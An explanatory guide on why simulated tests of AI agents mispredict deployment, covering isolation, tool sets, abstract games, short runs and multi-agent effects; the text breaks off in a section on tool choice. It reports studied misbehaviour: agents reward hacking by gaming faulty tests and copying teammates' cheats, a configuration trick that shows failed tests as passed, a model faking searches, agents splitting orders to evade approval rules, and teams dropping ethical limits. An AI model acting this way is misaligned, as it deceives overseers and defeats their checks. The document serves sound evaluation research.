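# When simulated tests of AI agents fail to predict real-world behaviour: agents tested alone, with few tools, in abstract games and for short periods

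## What a simulated test is meant to predict

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which acts in several steps toward a goal. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. At each step, the model reads the state of the task, picks an action such as a database query or an email, and receives the result, until it finishes or something stops it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. Deployment is the use of an agent on real work, with real users, data and consequences. A common way to predict how an agent will behave in deployment is to run a simulated test first, in which the real agent acts in an artificial environment, so its actions have no outside effect.

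In a simulated test, only the agent's surroundings should be artificial. For a purchasing agent, the warehouse, suppliers and money are invented, but the language model, its instructions and its tools should be the ones the company intends to deploy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists four parts of a full simulation: an environment that responds to actions, the agents, the infrastructure through which agents exchange messages and data, and the controls on them, such as access limits and monitoring. Reid and colleagues warn that anyone who rewords an agent's prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent.

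Safety is the obvious reason to simulate. A purchasing agent that goes wrong in a simulation wastes nobody's money. Safety matters even more when testing an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, that running such a model on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to predict.

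Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed in one run of a test and fail in the next, even from an identical starting point. A tester therefore needs many complete runs to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of runs that fail. A tester can simulate the same business quarter two hundred times, which no real company can live through. The tester can also change one thing, such as cutting off a tool, delaying a supplier or inserting a malfunctioning agent, and compare the results with everything else unchanged. Reid and colleagues regard simulation as the main tool for testing groups of agents before deployment, because each agent's decisions depend on a history of messages and events that a single prompt cannot reproduce. They also treat it as an early stage of testing, which ends with monitored real use.

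### External validity

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and Reid and colleagues take their account of it largely from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). It is easily confused with three related terms. Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all the relevant cases. For example, a coordination test in which every agent always has the same information leaves out much of what makes coordination hard. Criterion validity is agreement between the test and an outcome or standard that people already trust, such as when scores on basic coding tasks track success on harder ones. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it claims to measure. For instance, a count of messages in which agents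 express agreement is a poor measure of whether they coordinate. Criterion and external validity overlap when the trusted outcome is deployment itself, since a test that predicts deployment well has both.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test is valid only for a particular claim. For example, if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is decent evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. So nobody can judge whether a simulator is realistic until the tester has said what conclusion the results should support.

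Agreement between simulators is a poor substitute for a check against reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, replayed matched scenarios on a simulator and on real smart-home devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights. A camera pointed at the real lights recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second, that checks of the lights' final state had missed. A second simulator never disagreed with the first on the cases they shared, so comparing the two would not have revealed these failures. A flicker probably doesn't count as a failure if the claim is about lights in a living room, but it might if the claim is about a signal lamp. Road safety researchers have found the same problem with people. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers took a road test and drove two simulators. Their results on the two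 simulators largely matched, but there was little evidence that either set of results predicted how an expert assessor marked them on the road.

Studies of AI agents often have weak external validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on construct, content and external validity, and settled differences by majority vote. No study scored high on external validity. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so this finding is more about the tests than about today's agents.

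### Five simplifications

Reid and colleagues name five simplifications that make a simulated test feasible and weaken its external validity.

1. The tester examines one agent in isolation. Some failures arise only between agents. One is monoculture collapse, where agents that run on the same model share a blind spot, all make the same mistake, and appear to confirm one another.
2. The tester cuts down the action set, which is everything the agent is able to do in a given environment, including the tools it can call. An agent with two tools barely has to choose between them. If it is bad at deciding when to use which tool, that shows only once it has the larger set.
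3. The tester uses a toy scenario, often an abstract game: a situation reduced to a few moves and stated payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. Such games lack the complexity and surprises of real coordination. The values that agents display are also unstable, so a choice in one setting may not carry over to another.
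4. The tester watches for a short time. Agents that work side by side start to adapt to each other's strategies, and some behaviour appears only after they have.
5. The tester simplifies what the agent observes. Clean, structured inputs can conceal trouble with messy ones. Elsewhere in the guide an imaginary forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", and other agents order materials and book trucks to match. A test that supplied the figure as a plain number would never trigger the error.

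The guide focuses on organisations that control all of their own agents, and describes itself as a toolkit, not a prescription. It says that the resulting blind spots compound, but does not measure how large any of them is, alone or in combination. The list therefore shows where to look but gives no basis for saying that, for example, isolation matters twice as much as a short run. Other researchers have arrived at parts of the list separately. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluations should assess the agent in its environment, and point out that a cautious agent may become risk-seeking once it has competitors.

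Undoing all five simplifications at once may not make a test more predictive. Reid and colleagues note that as a simulation grows more complex, it can come to resemble real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to the particular system the tester cares about. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on the road. It found that the simulator gave valid results in at least a relative sense in about half of the studies and did not in a third, with no straightforward relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity. Added realism helps when it reproduces the conditions that cause the failure. Cherep and colleagues think test environments are drifting towards two extremes, realistic ones whose results are hard to interpret and abstract ones that isolate a capacity cleanly. They favour taking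 a realistic environment and changing one detail at a time.

### Four claims a test can support

How much realism a test needs depends on which of four claims it has to support: that a failure can happen, that one system fails more than another, that a failure will become more or less common, or how often it will occur. Suppose an agent fails in a share *s* of simulated runs and in a share *d* of comparable episodes in deployment, and let *k* be the ratio *d/s*. Nobody knows *k* in advance, and each claim requires more realism than the one before because the tester has to assume more about *k*.

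One failing run is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided that deployment will give the agent the same opportunity to fail. Crude simulations are useful for this, but even a hundred clean runs do not show that the failure is impossible. For example, Williams and colleagues use a method called deployment simulation, which takes real past conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, it would have exposed what they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is one fairly common misbehaviour, and they are careful not to overstate its significance.

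The claim that system A fails more than system B requires *k* to be similar for both. If A fails in 6% of simulated runs and B in 2%, A is also worse in deployment unless B's *k* is at least three times A's. An unrealistic test can therefore still rank systems correctly if the lack of realism affects them about equally. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a comparison needs matched conditions for the candidates but not every feature of deployment. Researchers on driving simulators similarly distinguish relative validity, where simulated behaviour approximates behaviour on the road, from absolute validity, where the two match exactly. *Simulator Validity*, a review chapter, finds that the evidence is good for relative validity but not for absolute validity.

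The equal-effect assumption can fail, though. Cherep and colleagues cite work by Voelcker and others in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two seemingly equivalent versions of a task. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared language models playing customers with real people in four countries on a set of retail tasks. Agents' success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, so a buyer can learn very little from a five-point gap between two agents that faced different simulated customers. Simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. If one agent fails mostly on hard tasks and another on moderate ones, such a test could rank them in the wrong order.

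Forecasting whether a failure will become more or less common after a release adds an assumption about time. The tester still compares the new version with the old one, but the result has to hold for next quarter's deployment against last quarter's, and in the meantime users bring different work and engineers connect different tools. The old version's *k* and the new version's *k* therefore apply to different circumstances. Using deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 categories of prohibited content whose real frequency changed by at least half. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which its staff had selected because they had provoked bad behaviour before, were correct for 7.

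Predicting how often a failure will occur requires the value of *k* itself. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor that allows for the test's lack of realism, which amounts to a deliberately cautious guess at *k*. Williams and colleagues call accurate rates the most ambitious measure of success, and note that they would also give the direction of change. Their forecasts tracked real rates closely overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the worst miss, they forecast calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

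These figures come mostly from chat, where the environment is simpler than an agent's. They do not by themselves prove the ordering of the claims, and the case for that ordering depends on the assumptions each claim needs. When the same team replayed an older public collection of conversations instead of OpenAI's own recent traffic, they could tell which of two models would behave better only 63.9% of the time. This is lower than their score on direction of change, but the data were worse and the comparison was not limited to large changes.

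### A stock agent and a cash-flow agent

Reid and colleagues use an invented retailer to illustrate how agents with sensible goals can conflict. One agent manages stock and is judged by the share of customer orders the company can fill. Another manages cash flow and is judged by how little money sits in unsold goods.

The stock agent finds that a product occasionally sells out, so it orders more until there are three months of supply in reserve. The cash-flow agent finds money tied up in slow-moving goods and begins to delay purchase orders. The stock agent responds by marking every order "critical", and the cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, and some products run out without warning while others pile up. Profits collapse even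 though both agents are still meeting their own targets.

Suppose the retailer had tested the stock agent alone, with a simulated supplier that accepts every order. With no delays to work around, the agent keeps the shelves full and passes. The cash-flow agent also passes its own separate test, which uses a fixed list of purchase orders, because the list cannot respond to a delay.

A test could include both agents but give them fewer actions. The stock agent might get one ordering tool, which accepts one order per product per day and has no priority setting, because a programmer wanted to keep the logs tidy. The agent then can't mark orders as critical or split them on the same day, so the absence of splitting in the test isn't evidence of what the agent would do with the company's real purchasing system. Removing the cash-flow agent's power to set approval rules has the same effect, because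 without an approval limit the stock agent has no reason to keep its orders under one.

An abstract game would remove the approval limit altogether. The tester might model the conflict as a shared budget from which each agent takes either a modest or a greedy amount in each round, and measure how often the agents cooperate. Even if they cooperated often, the retailer could still end up with a stream of $9,999 orders, because the game doesn't include the option of complying with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. An agent that rarely cooperated in the game could also behave well at work. Reid and colleagues similarly ask whether greed in a stylised prisoner's dilemma means greed in a complex negotiation over resources.

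Making a test too short is perhaps the easiest mistake to make, because everything else about the test can be right. The order splitting is the fifth step in a chain, and each step happens only after the effects of the previous one show up in stock levels or cash. A simulation that covers two weeks of trading might end with a slightly overfull warehouse and a few late orders, which would give a reviewer no reason to investigate.

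Correcting one of these simplifications does little if the others remain. A year-long test of the stock agent alone would only show more weeks of full shelves. Even a test with both agents, the full action set, a realistic company and plenty of time can hide the outcome if the tester grades each agent only on its own measure. This is a failure of construct validity, because the retailer cares about profit and neither measure captures it. Reid and colleagues propose simulating several months of purchasing and logging profitability alongside the two agents' own figures, while a separate language model classifies each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or policy-gaming. Such a test could show that order splitting can happen at this retailer, but predicting how many orders a month the agent will split would require much more evidence.

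### Comparing the test with the deployment

The table below compares a planned test with the deployment it should predict. The tester first writes the claim at the top, because a difference that would make a forecast of the failure rate unreliable may not matter if the claim is only that the failure can happen. For the retailer's stock agent, the action set row might read "one order per product per day" for the test, "any number of orders, with a priority setting" for the deployment, and "splitting orders to avoid approval" for the failure that the difference might hide. The last column takes the most thought, and is easier to fill in with help from someone who does the real work and knows how people already get round the rules. If nobody can name a failure that a difference might hide, the tester has some reason to keep that simplification.

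Claim the test should support: ____________________

| Simplification | In the test | In deployment | Failure the difference could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: which other agents are present, on which models, and what they can send one another | | | |
| Action set: tools, permissions and limits on each action | | | |
| Scenario: the rules, stakes and people the agent has to deal with | | | |
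| Duration: how long the agents run, and how many times each can respond to the others | | | |
| Observations: the form in which information reaches the agent, including errors and gaps | | | |

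## Testing agents together as well as alone

An agent team is a group of agents that work on shared or linked tasks and can see or message one another. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given, and in a team, other agents write much of that text. Testing one agent alone leaves that text out. If the text changes how the agent behaves, the agent's failure rate when tested alone is a poor guide to the team's failure rate.

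### How a team can fail when its members pass

One agent can misinterpret another agent's output and act on the mistake. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a city's power grid reports that a substation is "stable". To an engineer, this means the substation is no longer about to collapse but is still too fragile for a full load. An agent writing public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents they can use power normally, and the surge in demand knocks the substation out again. Each agent used the word correctly for its own job, so both would probably pass separate tests.

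Errors like this can spread from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains where each agent hands its work to the next, the share rose step by step. An agent is more likely to adopt an error that it receives from several others. If each mention has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, three independent mentions raise the chance to 49%.

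Companies often guard against errors by having several agents check the same thing. If three agents each miss 10% of faulty invoices independently, all three will miss only one faulty invoice in a thousand. If they tend to miss the same ones, it can be closer to one in ten. Agents running on the same model behave very similarly. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name.

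Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their errors are often similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the agreement may come from answers that had leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both simply pass easy questions and fail hard ones. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. Whatever the cause, three checkers that all fail on the same hard invoices give no more protection on those invoices than one.

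Agents also conform. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it which of two opinions every other agent held, and asked it to choose. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case the probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted one formula:

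P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to +1 (everyone holds the first), β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 6% of the time when 45 of 50 agents hold the second. A group can therefore stay stuck on an opinion that its members would mostly reject if they started from an even split. This did not happen for every model or topic; groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always returned to preferring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split.

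Conformity can also enlarge differences that are too small to notice in a solo test. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of 12 agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Two of the alerts differed only in one minor record. Agents deciding alone dismissed these two alerts at rates 4 percentage points apart. When agents in a group could see one another's decisions but not the reasons, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction. The experiment used one small model, and its instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, so it shows the effect of conformity once it is present but can't establish how much conformity to expect.

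Agents that agree with each other can also overlook information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts known to all of them pointed to the wrong option, while the facts that each agent held alone pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%.

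### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether coding agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent made it pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

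When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, whose members could open a shared record showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round this record was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Another experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A tester who hadn't compared the instructions would have blamed teamwork for the increase.

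The record itself had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record showed only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

Vaid gives two explanations, and both are probably right. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without any hint of where it came from, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of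 60.

Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it already showed the cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on the next problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that had started with an empty record). This increase mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

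The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so results from a network may depend on the task.

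Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study is therefore much better evidence of how easily a cheat spreads than of how often one starts in ordinary work.

### What copying does to an estimate

Suppose a company tests one agent, finds that it cheats in 7% of runs, and deploys a team of 16. If the agents cheat independently, the expected number of cheats is 16 × 0.07, or 1.12, so a manager might reasonably plan for about one bad submission per task. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%.

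Now suppose that all 16 agents see one another's first submissions and then try again, and that an accepted cheat leads 94% of the honest agents that see it to cheat. In 31% of teams nobody cheats in the first round, so there is nothing to copy. In the other 69%, about 15 of the 16 agents end up cheating. The average number of agents that have cheated is then:

1.12 + 0.94 × (16 × 0.687 − 1.12) ≈ 10.4

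The expression in brackets is the expected number of honest agents exposed to a cheat. With copying, the average is 10.4 cheats per team, more than nine times the original estimate. Almost no team has close to that number, because most have either no cheats or nearly 16. If only 34% of exposed agents copy, as happened when Vaid's AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, the average is about 4.5.

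This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the figures come from different conditions. The 7% is for lone agents whose instructions did not mention acceptance, and the 94% is for teams whose instructions did mention it. Vaid's real teams started at 33%. At that rate, a team of 16 would almost certainly contain a cheat in the first round.

The assumption that agents cheat independently is also doubtful. In the extreme case, 7% of tasks make every agent cheat and the rest make none cheat. The expected number of cheats is still 1.12, but the chance of at least one drops from 69% to 7%. Copying adds no cheats because, on any task, either every agent already cheats or there is no cheating to copy. A solo failure rate averaged over many tasks would be the same in this case as in the independent one, so the tester should also report the rate for each task.

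### Responsibility that no agent takes

A team can also fail when every agent does its own part well but none checks the whole. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each scenario was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

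A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. It scored ethics from 1 to 7, based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent also received a list of the team's roles and was told to simulate the team's discussions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the teams' proposals, but lower on business value.

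Some of the ethics gap came from refusals, because single agents declined the work more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues also had crowdworkers rather than ethicists rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The automatic grader's averages were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85, but the human ratings make it unlikely that the gap exists only because the grader rewards cautious wording.

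In the transcripts, when a manager agent divided up the work, any ethical limit that it left out of a written subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns by email, but agents with narrow roles ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors. The final proposal therefore came mostly from agents that had no objection. This kind of exclusion cannot occur when an agent is tested alone.

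Several of the same researchers investigated the cause in a second study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They gave the sepsis and news tasks to a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran each set-up about 30 times per model.

The sepsis system had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, and a $1,000 average covers treatment for only 14 people, so no system could meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the news recommender,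 the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than that of a single agent on the same model.

| Claude model | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap between solo and team performance on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. A buyer who tested teams only on the news task would have picked Mythos Preview, whose team missed the most additional sepsis cases. So neither a solo test nor a team test on a different task can replace testing a team on the task it will do.

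Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tried the finished system on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and attempted a fix. Teams did all of this less often than single agents. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the 84% is an association and may overstate the behaviours' effect.

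The most reliable remedy tested combined two measures. The manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished product and authorised to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the range of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The safety lead alone worked for only some models, and the document alone helped modestly.

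Review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. This was true whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. It fits what Shen and colleagues saw in their own software teams, where reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. A reviewer who checks one module can correctly approve it and still miss that the finished system sends sick patients home.

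### How team size matters

Tests of a small group of agents may not predict how a larger group behaves. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with an abstract coordination game in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same one of two words. They measured how each model responds to every possible recent history and used those probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly. Larger populations settled on the same word more consistently, and beyond some size the outcome was certain. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, individual agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so testing only groups of four would have led to the wrong prediction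 for larger groups.

The number of agents made little difference in some other experiments. When Vaid gave agents an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. With six failed but honest submissions in the record, 14% cheated. The contents of the record therefore mattered more than the number of agents. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of their consultancy with 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancy was organised.

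The number of agents can matter a lot when the work has many dependencies. Anthropic had between 10 and 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the number of agents rose, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by not editing one another's files.

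These results don't give a rule for predicting how a larger team will behave from a test of a smaller one. The safest choice is to test a team of the size the company plans to deploy, plus one smaller and one larger team, to see whether the result changes quickly with team size. If it does, adding two more agents later may require a new test.

### Running the paired test

The studies above ran the same model on the same task, both alone and in a team, and any tester can do the same with their planned team. The table adds three conditions that help explain any difference between the two results.

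| Condition | Compare it with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with solo instructions | The planned team | The total change from solo test to team |
| One agent with the team's instructions | One agent with solo instructions | The effect of wording, such as Vaid's acceptance sentence |
| One agent that reads a prepared record of a teammate's failure | The same agent with a record of honest work | Copying |
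| The planned team | One agent with the team's instructions | The effect of working together |
| The planned team with one faulty member | The planned team | How far a failure spreads once it has started |

A prepared record is an easy place to begin, because each run needs only one live agent. Many of Vaid's experiments worked this way. The failure in the record should be a real one from an earlier run. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A tester who invents the faulty example could easily mistake a vulnerable team for a resistant one.

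The faulty agent should fail in a way that is plausible for its job. In the retailer from the previous section, it might be a stock agent that has started splitting orders into amounts of $9,999. A stock agent for another region can then see in the purchasing log that the system approved those orders. The run with the planted agent measures how far the practice spreads, and the run without it measures how often the practice starts. Both are necessary because a failure that spreads to every agent but almost never starts may matter less than one that starts every week and does not spread.

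The tester should also vary who can see whose work, testing at least the planned arrangement and a version in which agents cannot see one another's submissions. More visibility isn't always worse, since in Magistrali and Shani's experiment the difference between the two similar alerts almost vanished when agents could read one another's reasons as well as their decisions. The tester should vary labels separately, because "accepted", "rejected" and no label gave very different results in Vaid's teams.

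Ordinary runs may also help to predict how a faulty agent would affect the group. Magistrali and Shani measured how honest agents responded to one another before any fault was present, and used this to forecast the effect of agents that always dismissed the alert. With 4 such agents among the 12, they forecast that the honest agents would dismiss it 65% of the time, and the measured figure was 66%. The same measurements predicted the response in groups of 24 and 48. If this works for larger models and less artificial tasks, testers could need far fewer runs with deliberately planted faulty agents.

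*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) summarises the result as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. A ratio above 1 means that the team adds errors rather than removing them. In the illustration with 16 agents, the ratio is about 9 if the error rate is the share of agents that cheat. When a company tests one agent but deploys a team, this ratio becomes part of *k*, the unknown ratio between simulated and real failure rates. The ratio is unstable if the single agent almost never fails, so the tester should also report both error rates.

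Each team run counts as one observation, however many agents take part. If one agent cheats and 15 teammates copy it, the tester has seen cheating start only once. Moderate differences therefore take many runs to detect. Distinguishing a 7% failure rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence takes about 100 runs per condition, though a handful is enough to detect a jump from 7% to 94%.

Averages can hide the most damaging runs, so testers should compare the worst runs too. Srinivasan and colleagues reported the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of runs fall below. On the sepsis task, the remedies ranked in much the same order by this score as by the average, which is reassuring. But with 30 runs, the 10th percentile depends on about three of them. Testers who care mainly about rare disasters need many more runs, or should at least read the transcripts of the worst ones.

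### Where the evidence conflicts

Not every model copies a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's runs and reported the faulty test every time. It evidently understood the fault, so inability doesn't explain why it didn't copy the cheat. For a team made up only of this model, the estimate of 10.4 cheats would be badly wrong, at least on this kind of task. This is a reason to run the test on the model that the company will use rather than skip it.

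Claude models can also be more prone to copying than OpenAI's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on coding tasks, then gave other models several of the small models' submissions as reference material. One cheat was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passed. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 52% to 85% of cases, depending on the number of examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

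The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they didn't test any of the same models for copying. Hu and colleagues also found that the form of the cheat matters. When it was a command that ended the program before any failure could register, rather than a configuration file, Opus 4.7 copied it in only 15% to 19% of cases. They suggest that the configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that an agent might reuse. They point out that low copying can also mean that a model failed to recognise or implement the trick, which may be why most of the weaker models they tested stayed near zero. A ranking of models by resistance to copying therefore applies only to the kind of cheat tested. Code review reduced the number of cheats that Hu and colleagues' teams of agents delivered, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

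Teams are not always worse than single agents. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between the two with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before on the news recommender. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that having one agent delegate to another made some models more likely to carry out harmful requests and others less likely. Because the effect can be good or bad, a company can't estimate how its agents will behave together by applying a fixed penalty to their solo results.

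The sepsis and news tasks can fairly be criticised for forcing every agent to sacrifice either safety or the business goal. Teams sacrificed more safety than agents working alone, but most real work involves less stark choices, and a team that can meet both goals may well do so. The 59-point gap therefore shows how differently a team can resolve a conflict between goals, but it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise. A tester can run the task twice, once with the conflict and once with a budget large enough to meet both goals. If the gap disappears in the second version, the company should look for places in its own business where targets conflict.

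Team tests are also simulations, with artificial features of their own. Most of these experiments used the same model for every team member, and many gave the members nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Tests that start every agent from the same blank state may therefore exaggerate shared blind spots. Testers can partly correct for this by giving each simulated agent the documents and past messages that its real counterpart would have. None of these studies compared a simulated team with the same team in deployment, so they are good evidence that interaction can change an agent's behaviour but cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for any particular company.

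## Choosing the tools the agent gets and what they return

Test designers have to build or imitate every tool in a simulated test, so they are tempted to give the agent only the tools its task requires. This distorts the failure rate. The agent hardly has to work out which tool to use and when, which is a common source of mistakes, and it can't take some harmful or unexpected actions that would be open to it in deployment. Both make it look safer than it is. But the agent may also lack a harmless way out of a difficult situation, such as asking a manager, which makes it look more dangerous. No single multiplier can correct for these distortions, because they pull in opposite directions and their sizes depend on which tools are missing.

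### Finding the right tool

Many agents access tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers provide tools to a language model. The model reads each tool's name and description before choosing one. A company may connect an agent to hundreds of tools, and researchers disagree about how much this harms the agent's performance.

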